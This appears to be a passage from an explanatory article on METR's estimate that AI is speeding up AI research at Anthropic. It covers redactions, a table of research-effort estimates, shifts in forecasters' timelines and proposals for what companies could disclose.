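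Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the earlier acceleration in ECI scores to April 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. A new training method can evidently double the pace without much help from AI systems doing research, which is a reason for caution about attributing other accelerations to them.

Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate on the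 company's behalf. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

If total progress doubles while the contribution from additional training compute stays the same, the contribution from software research must more than double. For example, if each contributed half of the earlier progress, the contribution from software research must triple.

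The table converts each estimate into research effort per ECI point, spreading it over the same 16 points. The rows on software progress assume that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Basis of the estimate | Rise in research effort | Per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's reports in April 2026 | 4-fold | 9% |
| The same, if human work is a third of research input | 1.6-fold | 3% |
| Highest median for value in METR's survey | 2-fold | 4% |
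| Software progress tripled, no duplicated work (λ = 1) | 3-fold | 7% |
| Software progress tripled, much duplicated work (λ = 0.5) | 9-fold | 14% |
| Needed for a self-sustaining acceleration if r is 1 | 12-fold | 15% |

All the estimates are below the threshold, but they vary widely, and the last nearly reaches it. If researchers duplicate one another's work, tripling the pace takes far more effort, so the same acceleration implies that AI has added more. The 16 points are also only a rough guide. Anthropic's internal models score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the figures per point, but most of the acceleration came late in the period, which would raise the latest ones. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains are below the threshold but likely approaching it.

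METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. It also said its estimate of the pace could be wrong, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration.

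### How the estimate moved forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) five days after METR's report. Every author now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

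Their main evidence was the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. The update is therefore more an interpretation of METR's result than an independent confirmation of it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

A forecast can move this far without assuming a singularity. In November 2026, the end of 2028 was about 26 months away. If progress had permanently doubled in speed and then accelerated no further, the progress expected over those 26 months would take 13, ending in late 2027. This comparison is rough because the earlier forecasts presumably allowed for some speed-up already, but it shows that the new dates depend heavily on whether the doubling is real and lasts, and much less on whether r is above 1.

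Forecasters had not expected this so soon. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a tripling a 20% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 8%.

### What the companies could publish

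AI companies already have figures that would reduce much of the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, and how research spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending, gives the growth of research effort, which people estimating r now have to guess from staff numbers or published papers. The spending breakdown would also show whether AI systems that do research account for anything close to the half or more of spending that the threshold seems to require.

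Companies could release growth rates and shares without describing their algorithms, which might partly answer McCandlish's objection. They now choose what to disclose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* notes that Anthropic has not released internal task data as detailed as OpenAI's. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports that include the share of research contributions made by AI.

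Better surveys would help too. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers, who see the output of a whole team. Managers could also estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would indicate how far extra AI researchers can get without extra chips.

An experiment could measure the missing elasticity directly. For a few months, a company could give randomly chosen teams its newest model while the others kept an older one, with the same computing power for experiments. It would then compare how much each team improved the company's algorithms, a more relevant measure than the number of tasks or lines of code. If the models were five ECI points apart and capability added 9% per point, the teams with the newer model would in effect have about 1.5 times the research effort of the others.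 At the 15% threshold, they would have about 2.2 times.
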